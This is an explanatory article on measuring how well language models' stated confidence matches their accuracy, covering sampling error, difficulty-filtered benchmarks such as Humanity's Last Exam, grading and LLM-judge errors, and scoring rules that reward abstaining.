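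The other measures are also imprecise with only 50 questions. If a model gets 5 of them wrong, each error carries a fifth of the weight in its AUROC, so moving one error from the lowest confidence to the highest lowers the AUROC by 0.2. If the model makes no confident errors on the 50 questions, its true rate of confident errors could still be nearly 6%.

An evaluator can check whether an ECE is larger than chance alone would produce by simulating a perfectly calibrated model. A program takes the tested model's confidences, randomly marks each answer right with probability equal to its confidence, and computes the ECE. Repeating this a few thousand times shows what ECEs a perfectly calibrated model would get on a test of this size. In the ten-answer example, a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get six or fewer right about one time in seven, so ten answers are too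 few to call the model overconfident.

### The hard-easy effect

Using more questions reduces sampling error but doesn't remove the influence of question difficulty. Michael and colleagues found an average gap of nine points, but the gap varied widely between their six question sets. Three of their models show the pattern on a reading test from the SAT, the American college admission exam, and on logic puzzles from the law school admission test.

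| Model and test | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, reading | 98% | 76% | −22 points |
| o3, logic puzzles | 97% | 82% | −15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reading | 99% | 83% | −16 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4, logic puzzles | 45% | 71% | +26 points |
| GPT-4o, reading | 93% | 79% | −14 points |
| GPT-4o, logic puzzles | 36% | 86% | +50 points |

GPT-4o was more confident on the puzzles, where it was usually wrong, than on the reading questions, where it was nearly always right. The puzzles were easy for o3, which was underconfident on both tests. How hard a question is depends on the model, so the same test can make one model look overconfident and another underconfident. These gaps are well beyond sampling error, even though only 86 puzzles were left after cleaning.

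The researchers built LifeEval because reading questions and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty. Suppose a model guesses that an American man who has reached 25 will die at 78. The actual probability that the guess is within five years of the truth is the sum of his probabilities of dying at each age from 73 to 83. Each of these is the probability that he survives to that age multiplied by the probability that he then dies at that age, and both come from official US life tables.

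The researchers can adjust the margin, the sex and the starting age to make the question harder or easier without changing the kind of question. They can also calculate the best possible score for each version, which is the largest share of the distribution that one guess can capture. The best possible score averages 56.8%. Because guesses are scored against a real probability instead of one person's death, the score doesn't depend on the luck of a single outcome.

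Between the one-year and the 20-year margin, the real chance of success rose by 82 points, but mean confidence rose by only 46. Such a weak response to difficulty is enough to produce overconfidence on the hardest questions and underconfidence on the easiest, even without a general tendency toward overconfidence. Suppose a model's confidence is always 40 points plus half its accuracy. At 20% accuracy, its confidence is 50%, which is 30 points too high. At 80% accuracy, its confidence is exactly right, and at 100% accuracy, its confidence is 90%, which is 10 points too low.

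Models differ greatly in how much their confidence responds to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises as the best possible score falls. For Claude Haiku 3 the slope was 0.996, so each one-point fall in the best possible score added about a point of overconfidence, because the model's confidence hardly changed. For DeepSeek-R1 the slope was only 0.053.

The nine-point gap over all six sets therefore depends partly on which questions went into the average. More logic puzzles would have made it larger, and more reading questions might have eliminated it.

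### Reasoning and calibration

DeepSeek-R1, unlike Claude Haiku 3, is a reasoning model, and the reasoning models tested on LifeEval were better calibrated as a group. The five models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 3.7 points, against 15.0 for the six chat models. Their guesses scored only slightly higher, at 54.2% against 52.8%, so nearly all of their advantage was in how well their confidence matched their correctness.

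Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables, which would let them work out the right confidence. An LLM judge looked for specific table values in the models' explanations and found strong evidence in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But it found such evidence in fewer than 1% of the explanations from the two Claude reasoning models. Their ECEs of 4.0 and 6.3 points were still lower than the 8.5 of GPT-4o, the best chat model, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

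The comparison has other weaknesses. The reasoning and chat models also differ in age and size, and the labels are rough. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model but got 97% of the logic puzzles right, more than twice the score of Claude Sonnet 4, which counts as a reasoning model. On the science trivia, each group had an average ECE between 6 and 7 points. In another set, models rated their confidence in answers that someone else had supplied, about half of which were made up. Claude Sonnet 4 was 96% confident on average, but 52% of the answers were right, the largest gap of any model on that set.

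Mei and colleagues avoid the problem of unlike groups by varying how long the same model reasons. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both from early 2025, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Their abstract concludes that reasoning models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning, which sounds like the opposite of the LifeEval result. The detailed results are more mixed:

- On average over the five question sets, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration.
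- On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and the ECE fell by 5.5%.
- On StrategyQA, where the models already did fairly well, neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose by much more.
- On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, the ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

The last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because when every answer is wrong, accuracy is zero and the ECE equals mean confidence. More reasoning made the models more accurate overall, and a well-calibrated model should become more confident as its accuracy improves, including on some questions it still gets wrong. Evidence that reasoning harms calibration would have to show confidence rising more than accuracy over all answers, right and wrong, and of these results only SimpleQA shows that.

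The type of question probably accounts for most of the disagreement. In LifeEval, a model can estimate the probability itself by reasoning about how widely ages at death vary. In GPQA, it can reason its way to a better answer. SimpleQA questions are about isolated facts, and a model that doesn't know a date can't derive it, so further reasoning mostly adds arguments for its first guess.

One case in the paper shows this and a possible remedy. Asked when the painter Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from the sculptor Richard Serra, a model answered 1961 with 75% confidence, based on rough biographical dates. The reference answer is 1969. When given its own reasoning in a fresh session and told to find the flaws, the model identified that the reasoning relied on guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

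This kind of review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA. It worsened calibration for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the share of that model's answers with confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. A neutral prompt, which asked for a new confidence without mentioning flaws, slightly raised the average ECE. All of these models are well behind the current frontier, so it is unclear whether the review would improve or worsen calibration in newer ones.

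### Questions chosen because models missed them

Choosing questions by whether a model got them wrong can create an overconfidence gap where none existed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each and gets 800 right. An evaluator who wants a harder test keeps only the 200 it missed. On those 200, accuracy is 0% and mean confidence is still 80%, a gap of 80 points. AUROC can't be computed because there are no right answers left to compare with the wrong ones.

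A different model would show a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, depending on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the model used as the filter. For example, another calibrated model might state 80% on all 1,000 questions. If its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, it will still get about 80% of the 200 right and show no gap, but if it gets only half of them right, the gap is 30 points.

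Humanity's Last Exam is a test of this kind. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A short-answer question passed only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and expert reviewers reduced these to a public set of 2,500. The paper acknowledges that low scores are "partially by design". Even the early models scored above zero, because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts.

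SimpleQA used a similar but milder filter. According to Mei and colleagues, it kept only questions that GPT-4 had answered wrong at least once.

The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam. The first two rows come from the 2026 paper, and the rest from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale AI's figures as of May 2026. Calibration error is the RMS version. The last column is 100 minus accuracy, the calibration error a model with the same accuracy would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

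| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 points | 97 points |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 points | 75 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 points | 64 points |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 points | 59 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 points | 56 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 points | 54 points |

Calibration error has fallen a lot since GPT-4o, but much of the drop comes from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got nearly half of the questions right, but its calibration error was still almost as high as if it had been certain of every answer. When each model's error is compared with what it would be if the model were always certain, Gemini did no better than GPT-4o.

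On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in autumn 2026, the most accurate model got 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39 points. The runner-up got 46.5% right with an error of 20 points, the lowest on the board. The runner-up's accuracy was nearly the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but its error was 31 points lower. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain such a large difference between two models released long after the questions were originally filtered. Comparing models on this test is therefore more informative than looking at any one model's calibration error.

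Even so, a lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at recognising its mistakes. Han and colleagues tested this in April 2025 on o3, which had a much lower error than earlier models. They kept its answers but replaced each confidence with a random number from 0 to 100. The error was 36 points with the random numbers and 34 with o3's own confidences. They found no strong relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy. o3 had spread its confidences over the whole range instead of bunching them near 100%, which is enough to lower the error on a test where most answers are wrong. Stating 0% for every answer would have given o3 an error of 20 points, because its accuracy was 20%.

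The same model was too cautious on easy questions. On GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems, o3 got 97% right with a mean confidence of 84%. Its calibration error was 24 points, and asking it to explain its confidence cut that to 9 without changing its accuracy. From GSM8k to the harder test, o3's accuracy fell by 76 points and its confidence by 29, which is the hard-easy effect again.

Filtered tests can reasonably be used to measure confidence on hard questions. A question about the tendons attached to a small bone in a hummingbird's tail is obviously obscure, and a model with good judgement should be less sure of its answer than it would be on a school quiz. Users with expert questions also need to know how models behave on them. But the result should not be treated as a model's general level of overconfidence. An evaluator who wants to measure both could choose questions that experts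 consider difficult, without first checking which ones models get wrong, or publish results for the rejected questions as well.

Questions are still being filtered by difficulty. Scale Labs reports that the September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling, an updated edition of the exam, replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a held-out set. If "easy" means that current models were answering them correctly, the change will lower accuracy and widen the gap between confidence and accuracy, even for models that haven't changed.

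Safety assessments already use these figures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that ranks leading models by their average score on six tests, one of which measures miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam. The others cover risks such as weak jailbreak resistance and deliberate deception. A developer could improve a model's ranking by training it to state lower confidence on questions that look like expert exam questions, even if the model became no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

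## How grading errors change the confidence result

A grading error can change the measured confidence result even though the model's answers and confidences stay the same. The size and direction of the change depend on which answers the grader grades incorrectly.

### The ten answers marked again

In the ten-answer example, the model gave six answers at 90% confidence, four of them right, and four at 60%, two of them right. Suppose those labels are correct, but a substring matcher rejects two of the right answers at 90% because the model paraphrased the reference answer. Measured accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. The last column of the table shows the result if the matcher instead rejects the two right answers at 60%.

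| Measure | True labels | Two rejected at 90% | Two rejected at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Confident errors, 90% level | 2 in 10 | 4 in 10 | 2 in 10 |

When a grader wrongly rejects correct answers, the gap between the model's average confidence and its measured accuracy rises by the same amount whether those answers were confident or hesitant, because the gap depends only on how many answers the grader accepts. AUROC also depends on which answers it rejects. Rejecting confident answers can push AUROC below chance, while rejecting hesitant ones can make the model look good at recognising its own mistakes. Knowing that a grader wrongly rejects two answers in ten is therefore not enough to correct an AUROC.

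### How a wrong label shifts a comparison

Evaluators often compare two confidence rules, or ways of assigning a probability to the same answers. For example, they might compare the model's stated confidence with a recalibrated version of it or with a constant probability. Feng and colleagues derive an exact formula for how grading errors shift such a comparison under the Brier score.

Take one answer with confidence *c*, true label *y* and grader's label *s*. The grading error changes the answer's squared difference by

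(*c* − *s*)² − (*c* − *y*)² = *s*² − *y*² − 2*c*(*s* − *y*)

The part *s*² − *y*² doesn't involve the confidence, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rule's score from the other's. If the two rules give the answer confidences *a* and *b*, the difference between their Brier scores shifts by

shift = −2 × average of (*a* − *b*)(*s* − *y*)

A positive shift counts against the first rule, because lower Brier scores are better.

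In the ten-answer example, stated confidence has a Brier score of 0.27 and a constant 60% has 0.24, so stated confidence is worse by 0.03. If the matcher wrongly rejects the two answers at 90%, the scores become 0.43 and 0.28, and the gap grows to 0.15. The formula gives the same change. Each rejected answer has a confidence difference of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a label error of −1, so the shift is −2 × (2 × 0.3 × −1) / 10 = 0.12. If the matcher instead rejects the two right answers at 60%, the shift is zero because their stated confidence equals the constant.

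Marking a right answer wrong always favours the rule that gave it less confidence, and marking a wrong answer right has the opposite effect. Exact match and substring matching mostly make the first kind of mistake, so they tend to favour rules that lower a model's confidence, whether or not it was too high.

### Choosing a rule with faulty labels

In their pilot study, Feng and colleagues tested whether grading errors could change a practical decision. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, stated a probability for each answer. The researchers fitted Platt and isotonic conversions using only exact-match labels, then picked the rule with the best Brier score for each model and question set. They fixed every choice before people labelled the held-out answers.

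People could mark 141 of the held-out answers right or wrong. When these answers were graded by exact match, the chosen rules appeared to improve on raw stated confidence by 0.239 Brier points. With human labels, the rules were 0.103 points worse than raw stated confidence (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166).

The reversal makes sense because exact match marks so many right answers wrong that a conversion fitted to its labels lowers confidence that was roughly correct. In one case, it lowered the confidence in a right answer from 100% to 72%.

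If a system showed users only answers with at least 80% confidence, using the chosen rules instead of raw confidence would have made it show 57.4 fewer right answers per 100 and withhold only 7.8 more wrong ones. Lowering the threshold can't fully fix this. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that both approaches accepted about the same number of answers, the chosen rules let through 17 wrong answers, compared with 11 for raw confidence.

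The effect was much smaller in a repeat with 255 new questions. An isotonic conversion scored 0.121 points better than raw confidence under exact-match grading, but 0.017 points worse under human labels. The interval for the difference under human labels, from −0.031 to 0.060, includes zero unless the 32 replies in which a model abstained count as failures. The pilot therefore shows that faulty labels can reverse a choice, but not how often they do.

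Better graders don't always change which confidence rule is chosen. On the pilot answers, substring matching led to the same poor choice as exact match, while three LLM judges led to raw confidence, the best rule according to human labels. On 998 other answers, with confidences from Qwen3-8B, substring matching and the LLM judges all led to a rule within 0.002 points of the best. Only exact match and token overlap led to clearly worse results, by 0.042.

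### Random errors

Grading errors that are unrelated to confidence make AUROC less informative, but they don't favour any one method on average. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, work out the effect for a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the grader flips each label with probability *p*, a true AUROC of *A* becomes

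measured AUROC = *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*

If each label is wrong with probability *p*, both labels in a compared pair are right with probability (1 − *p*)², and these pairs contribute the true AUROC, *A*. Both labels are wrong with probability *p*², which reverses the comparison and contributes 1 − *A*. In the remaining pairs, one label is wrong, so the two answers are actually both right or both wrong. Either answer is equally likely to have the higher confidence, and these pairs contribute 0.50. With *A* = 0.80 and *p* = 0.10, the measured AUROC is 0.81 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.74. A weaker method with a true AUROC of 0.70 would fall to 0.66. The better method still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08.

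Random grading errors lower the measured AUROC more when most of a model's answers are right. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula that covers unequal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right and the grader flips 10% of the labels at random. Half of the answers labelled wrong are then actually right, and the measured AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.65. A strong model can therefore seem poor at recognising its mistakes mainly because the grader has marked so many right answers as wrong.

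Random grading errors also distort the overconfidence gap. Flipping 10% of the labels lowers measured accuracy from 80% to 74%, which adds six points to the gap. If the true accuracy is 20%, the same error rate raises measured accuracy to 26% and subtracts six points from the gap.

Random noise in correctness scores preserves the ranking of confidence methods only on average. In a single test, it can still swap methods with similar results. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to correctness scores, the ranking of six confidence methods became unstable as the noise increased.

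### Errors tied to length

When a grader and a confidence method share a bias, the method gets credit for predicting the grader's mistakes. Santilli and colleagues show this with answer length. Confidence based on token probabilities tends to be lower for longer answers, and word-overlap graders such as ROUGE-L F1 also penalise extra words. When a model gives a right answer in a long sentence, the confidence method gives it a low score and the grader marks it wrong, so the evaluation counts the low score as a success for the confidence method.

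The researchers tested eight confidence methods with seven graders, on four question sets and four small models that are now well behind today's best. As a baseline, they also used answer length, counting longer answers as less certain. Length did about as well as serious methods when graders compared word overlap or numerical representations of the text, but it came last when LLMs judged the answers. Four people marked each of 450 answers, and the LLM judges agreed with them more than the other graders did.

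The grader most like substring matching did fairly well. It required every word of the reference to appear in the answer, in order but not necessarily together. It didn't depend on answer length, and it agreed with people better than any other grader except the LLM judges. But like substring matching, it can wrongly accept a list of several answers because one of them matches the reference.

The annotators judged only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, so the study can't reveal errors caused by a faulty reference.

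### Errors tied to hedging

When a study reads confidence from an answer's wording, hedges may bias the LLM judge that grades the answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were right, then had five models grade them against reference answers. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's right answers without hedges but only 48% with them. Llama 3 70B accepted 95% and 92%, respectively. Human graders showed no such bias.

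This bias can make meaningless hedges look informative. Suppose a model hedges half of its answers at random, and 80% of both the hedged and unhedged answers are right. The true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as Llama 3 8B, the measured AUROC would be 0.75. With Llama 3 70B's rates, it would be 0.53.

Those judges are old, and the size of the effect in current ones is unclear, but researchers still study it. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests judges for "confidence bias" with wrong answers that open with phrases such as "It is an indisputable fact that". *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) runs a broader set of twelve bias tests. The median LLM judge from 2026 changed about 10 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with about 9 for GPT-4o. Evaluators can avoid much of the hedging problem by removing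 the hedges from an answer before grading it for correctness.

### Picking a grader to favour a method

Different graders favour different methods, so a researcher could improve a method's apparent rank just by choosing a grader that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues tried this with 14 confidence methods. For each method, they looked for the grader and settings that ranked it highest, then counted how often it finished in the top three.

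Thirteen of the 14 methods reached the top three more often under the graders most favourable to them than under an average of LLM judges. A method based on the least likely token in the answer rose from 12.5% of the time to 50%, and answer length alone rose from 31% to 56%. A reader who sees results from only one grader can't rule out that it was chosen to favour a method, though the experiment doesn't show that anyone has done this in published work.

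A researcher can also accidentally choose a grader that distorts the results. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used software for the word-overlap measure BLEU returns zero if either text has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in their question sets had one or two words, so even a perfect answer to most questions would score zero.

The examples in an LLM judge's prompt can have a large effect on measured accuracy. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a model's answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts in those examples. More "yes" examples raised measured accuracy by up to 26.8 points, while more "no" examples didn't push it below the accuracy based on human verdicts. The study used only one judge and one answering model. If the effect holds elsewhere, a developer could erase a 25-point overconfidence gap without changing the model.

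### Using several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing AUROC separately under several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's score was as high as 0.04, about as large as the differences between many methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

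Averaging judges' scores removes only the errors on which the judges differ, so errors caused by a shared reference remain. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that were factually right but labeled wrong based on the references. LLM judges given only the references scored these answers about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

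effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items. Grading an answer against a reference is usually a clearer task, so the correlation could be different there, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that it is zero.

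### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small sample of human labels can correct errors that all the judges share. The evaluator measures how far the judge's accuracy figure is off on the sample, then subtracts that error from the figure for the full test:

corrected accuracy = judge's accuracy on the test − average of (judge's label − human label) on the sample

Suppose a judge marks 62% of 1,000 answers correct. On a separate random sample of 100 answers, it marks 11 wrong that people mark correct and 1 correct that people mark wrong, so it understates accuracy by 10 points. Correcting for this raises the accuracy to 72% and shrinks the overconfidence gap by 10 points.

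*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for samples of any size, and gives a formula for its variance. Here, adding the judge's labels to the 100 human labels narrows the margin of error from about 9 points either way to about 7, which is still too wide to tell whether a five-point gap is real.

The same subtraction works for the Brier score, because it is also an average over answers, but it doesn't work directly for AUROC, which compares pairs of answers.

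*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that the correction works even when the judge has an unknown bias, as long as humans label a random sample of the answers well. Random sampling can still favour the answers most useful to label if the evaluator adjusts for it. Feng and colleagues labelled all 167 answers on which their graders disagreed and a random 233 of the other 831, then gave each of the 233 more weight.

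A correction for a judge's grading errors on one model may not suit another. In a test on biology questions in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the judge Mistral Large accepted Qwen 2.5 7B's right answers 38 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, but the difference was only 9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler shows that applying the same correction to two models can reverse which one appears more accurate. Comparing two models' overconfidence therefore requires human labels for both.

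*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in the human labels carry over into the correction. If the annotators and the judge rely on the same faulty reference, they will agree and the correction will be close to zero.

### Tasks with exact answers

Another remedy is to choose tasks that a program can mark exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest programming problems with automatic tests and writing tasks with rules that software can check, such as a required word count. Labels made this way don't vary from judge to judge, and they can also show which judges are weak. On the writing task, only the largest judges with a specially adapted prompt ranked the confidence methods even roughly as the exact checks did.

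Results from programming may not apply to factual questions. Different confidence methods did well on programming and on question answering, and no method was best everywhere. Liu and colleagues stay closer to factual questions by inserting multiple-choice options as if the model had written them, but they warn that methods trained on a model's activations may do worse on text the model didn't produce.

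Exact marking also can't help if the answer key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised Humanity's Last Exam, and eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version. On questions with a faulty problem or answer, they gained 30 to 40 points. If the models' confidence stayed about the same, their overconfidence gaps on the original exam were 7 to 10 points too large. Some of the gain may come from clearer questions, which could also have changed the models' confidence.

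### Reporting more than one grader

Reporting results under both a strict and a lenient grader shows how much the measured overconfidence depends on grading. If the strict grader never accepts a wrong answer and the lenient one never rejects a right answer, the true accuracy lies between the two scores, and the true overconfidence gap lies between the two measured gaps. For example, a model with 85% mean confidence that scores 60% under the strict grader and 75% under the lenient one is overconfident by 10 to 25 percentage points.

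AUROC has no such guarantee. In the ten-answer example, wrongly rejecting the same number of correct answers moved it to either 0.42 or 0.83. To measure AUROC, the evaluator needs human labels for at least some of the answers on which the graders disagree.

Some researchers test their results by adding artificial grading errors. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that 13 models were on average only 0.005 more confident, on a scale from 0 to 1, when their self-evaluations were correct than when they were wrong. The researchers randomly flipped 10% to 30% of the judges' labels and concluded that label noise didn't explain their main finding. When they repeated the comparison using only cases where all the judges agreed, the difference was still only 0.008.

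Randomly flipping labels is a good test for random errors, but it can't detect a bias that the judges share. The check on unanimous cases can also miss such a bias, because judges can agree on a wrong label. A more demanding test would flip labels selectively, for example by marking long or hedged correct answers as wrong, and report how many of these errors it takes to reverse the conclusion.

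## Scoring when the model may decline to answer

A model also shows its confidence by answering or declining. If it replies "I don't know" to the paracetamol question, its confidence was presumably below some threshold, and if it replies "8 grams", its confidence was presumably above it. This signal has only two values, but the evaluator doesn't have to ask for a number or interpret hedges. However, the threshold is unknown, and the prompt can change it. A model will guess if it is required to answer, but may decline if it is told that mistakes will be penalized.

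### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Under plain accuracy, "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday when it has no information about the date. Guessing gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while abstaining gives it none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, because whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one has some chance of being right.

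SimpleQA makes the problem visible because it grades each response to its 4,326 questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI compares two of its own models on it. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% |

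o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but it makes almost three times as many mistakes. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. The last column also puts it ahead, but that measure would be a poor main score because a model could reach 100% by answering only the one question it was surest of.

Kalai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and abstained on 2.6%. When the researchers told the models to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. o4-mini had led in the first test only because it guessed more often.

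### Deriving the penalty

To discourage guessing, an evaluator can subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above a chosen threshold *t*, the evaluator sets *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*) and solves for the penalty:

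*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. A model with 80% confidence in a drug dose should answer under the 3-point penalty, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. It should abstain under the 9-point penalty, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point.

The evaluator can create the same incentives without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, *t* points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* recovers the original 1, 0 and −*L*. Kalai and colleagues mostly use this version because it is easier to explain. For example, if abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

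Penalties also magnify grading errors. When the grader wrongly rejects a correct answer, the model loses 1 point under plain accuracy but 1 + *L* points with a penalty of *L*. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and the grader rejects 10 of the answers. Accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. With a 9-point penalty, the total falls from 100 points to 90 − 90 = 0, the same as for a model that never answered. Scoring with a high threshold therefore requires a much better grader than measuring accuracy does.

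### The case for open rubrics

OpenAI first published the argument in September 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It covers how false statements arise in training and why they persist.

The first half concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of text. Kalai and colleagues show that any such model can also be used to classify statements as valid or erroneous, based on whether it gives them high or low probability. The model's rate of false statements must be at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate. A model can learn to avoid misspellings because spelling follows patterns, but it has no pattern from which to learn birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

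Later training could teach the model to abstain on these facts, and techniques for reducing such errors exist. The second half of the argument is that developers have little reason to use them while the main leaderboards score accuracy. The researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

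They also object to treating the calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam as a measure of false claims. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but a user who ignores the confidence numbers still gets only wrong answers.

One proposal is to keep the existing benchmarks but state the scoring in the question, which is called an open rubric. For example, the model might be told that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Evaluators can then repeat the test with different penalties. The right penalty depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

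The researchers tested four models on SimpleQA with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if it finds them inconsistent. Each cell shows the average score without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, model told to guess | 1-point penalty, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
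| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would drop it. When the prompt stated the scoring, the safeguard raised every score. The middle column is not quite a fair comparison because it uses a different safeguard. Abstaining makes no sense when the model must guess, so the researchers used a safeguard that picks the better of the two answers instead.

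All four models also scored higher with the safeguard when wrong answers carried a 1-point penalty that the prompt didn't mention. Stating the penalty also tests whether the model adapts to it. Without the safeguard, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty was hidden and 0.18 when the prompt stated it. Models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at the 3-point and 9-point penalties, so they would have done better by never answering. These negative scores are direct evidence of overconfidence, and measuring them doesn't require asking the models how confident they are.

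The experiment supports the claim that scoring by accuracy makes a useful safeguard look harmful. It doesn't test the larger claim that developers would build more cautious models if leaderboards changed.

### Objections and the distributional correctness score

OpenAI argues that adding new benchmarks for false claims without changing the existing ones would not be enough, because such benchmarks already exist and have little effect against hundreds of others that reward guessing. It also argues that even better models will never get everything right and will always need to abstain sometimes, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public.

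Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so a model could adapt well to stated penalties and still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. The three grades also don't account for replies such as "I would guess 4 grams", which give an answer and warn that it may be wrong.

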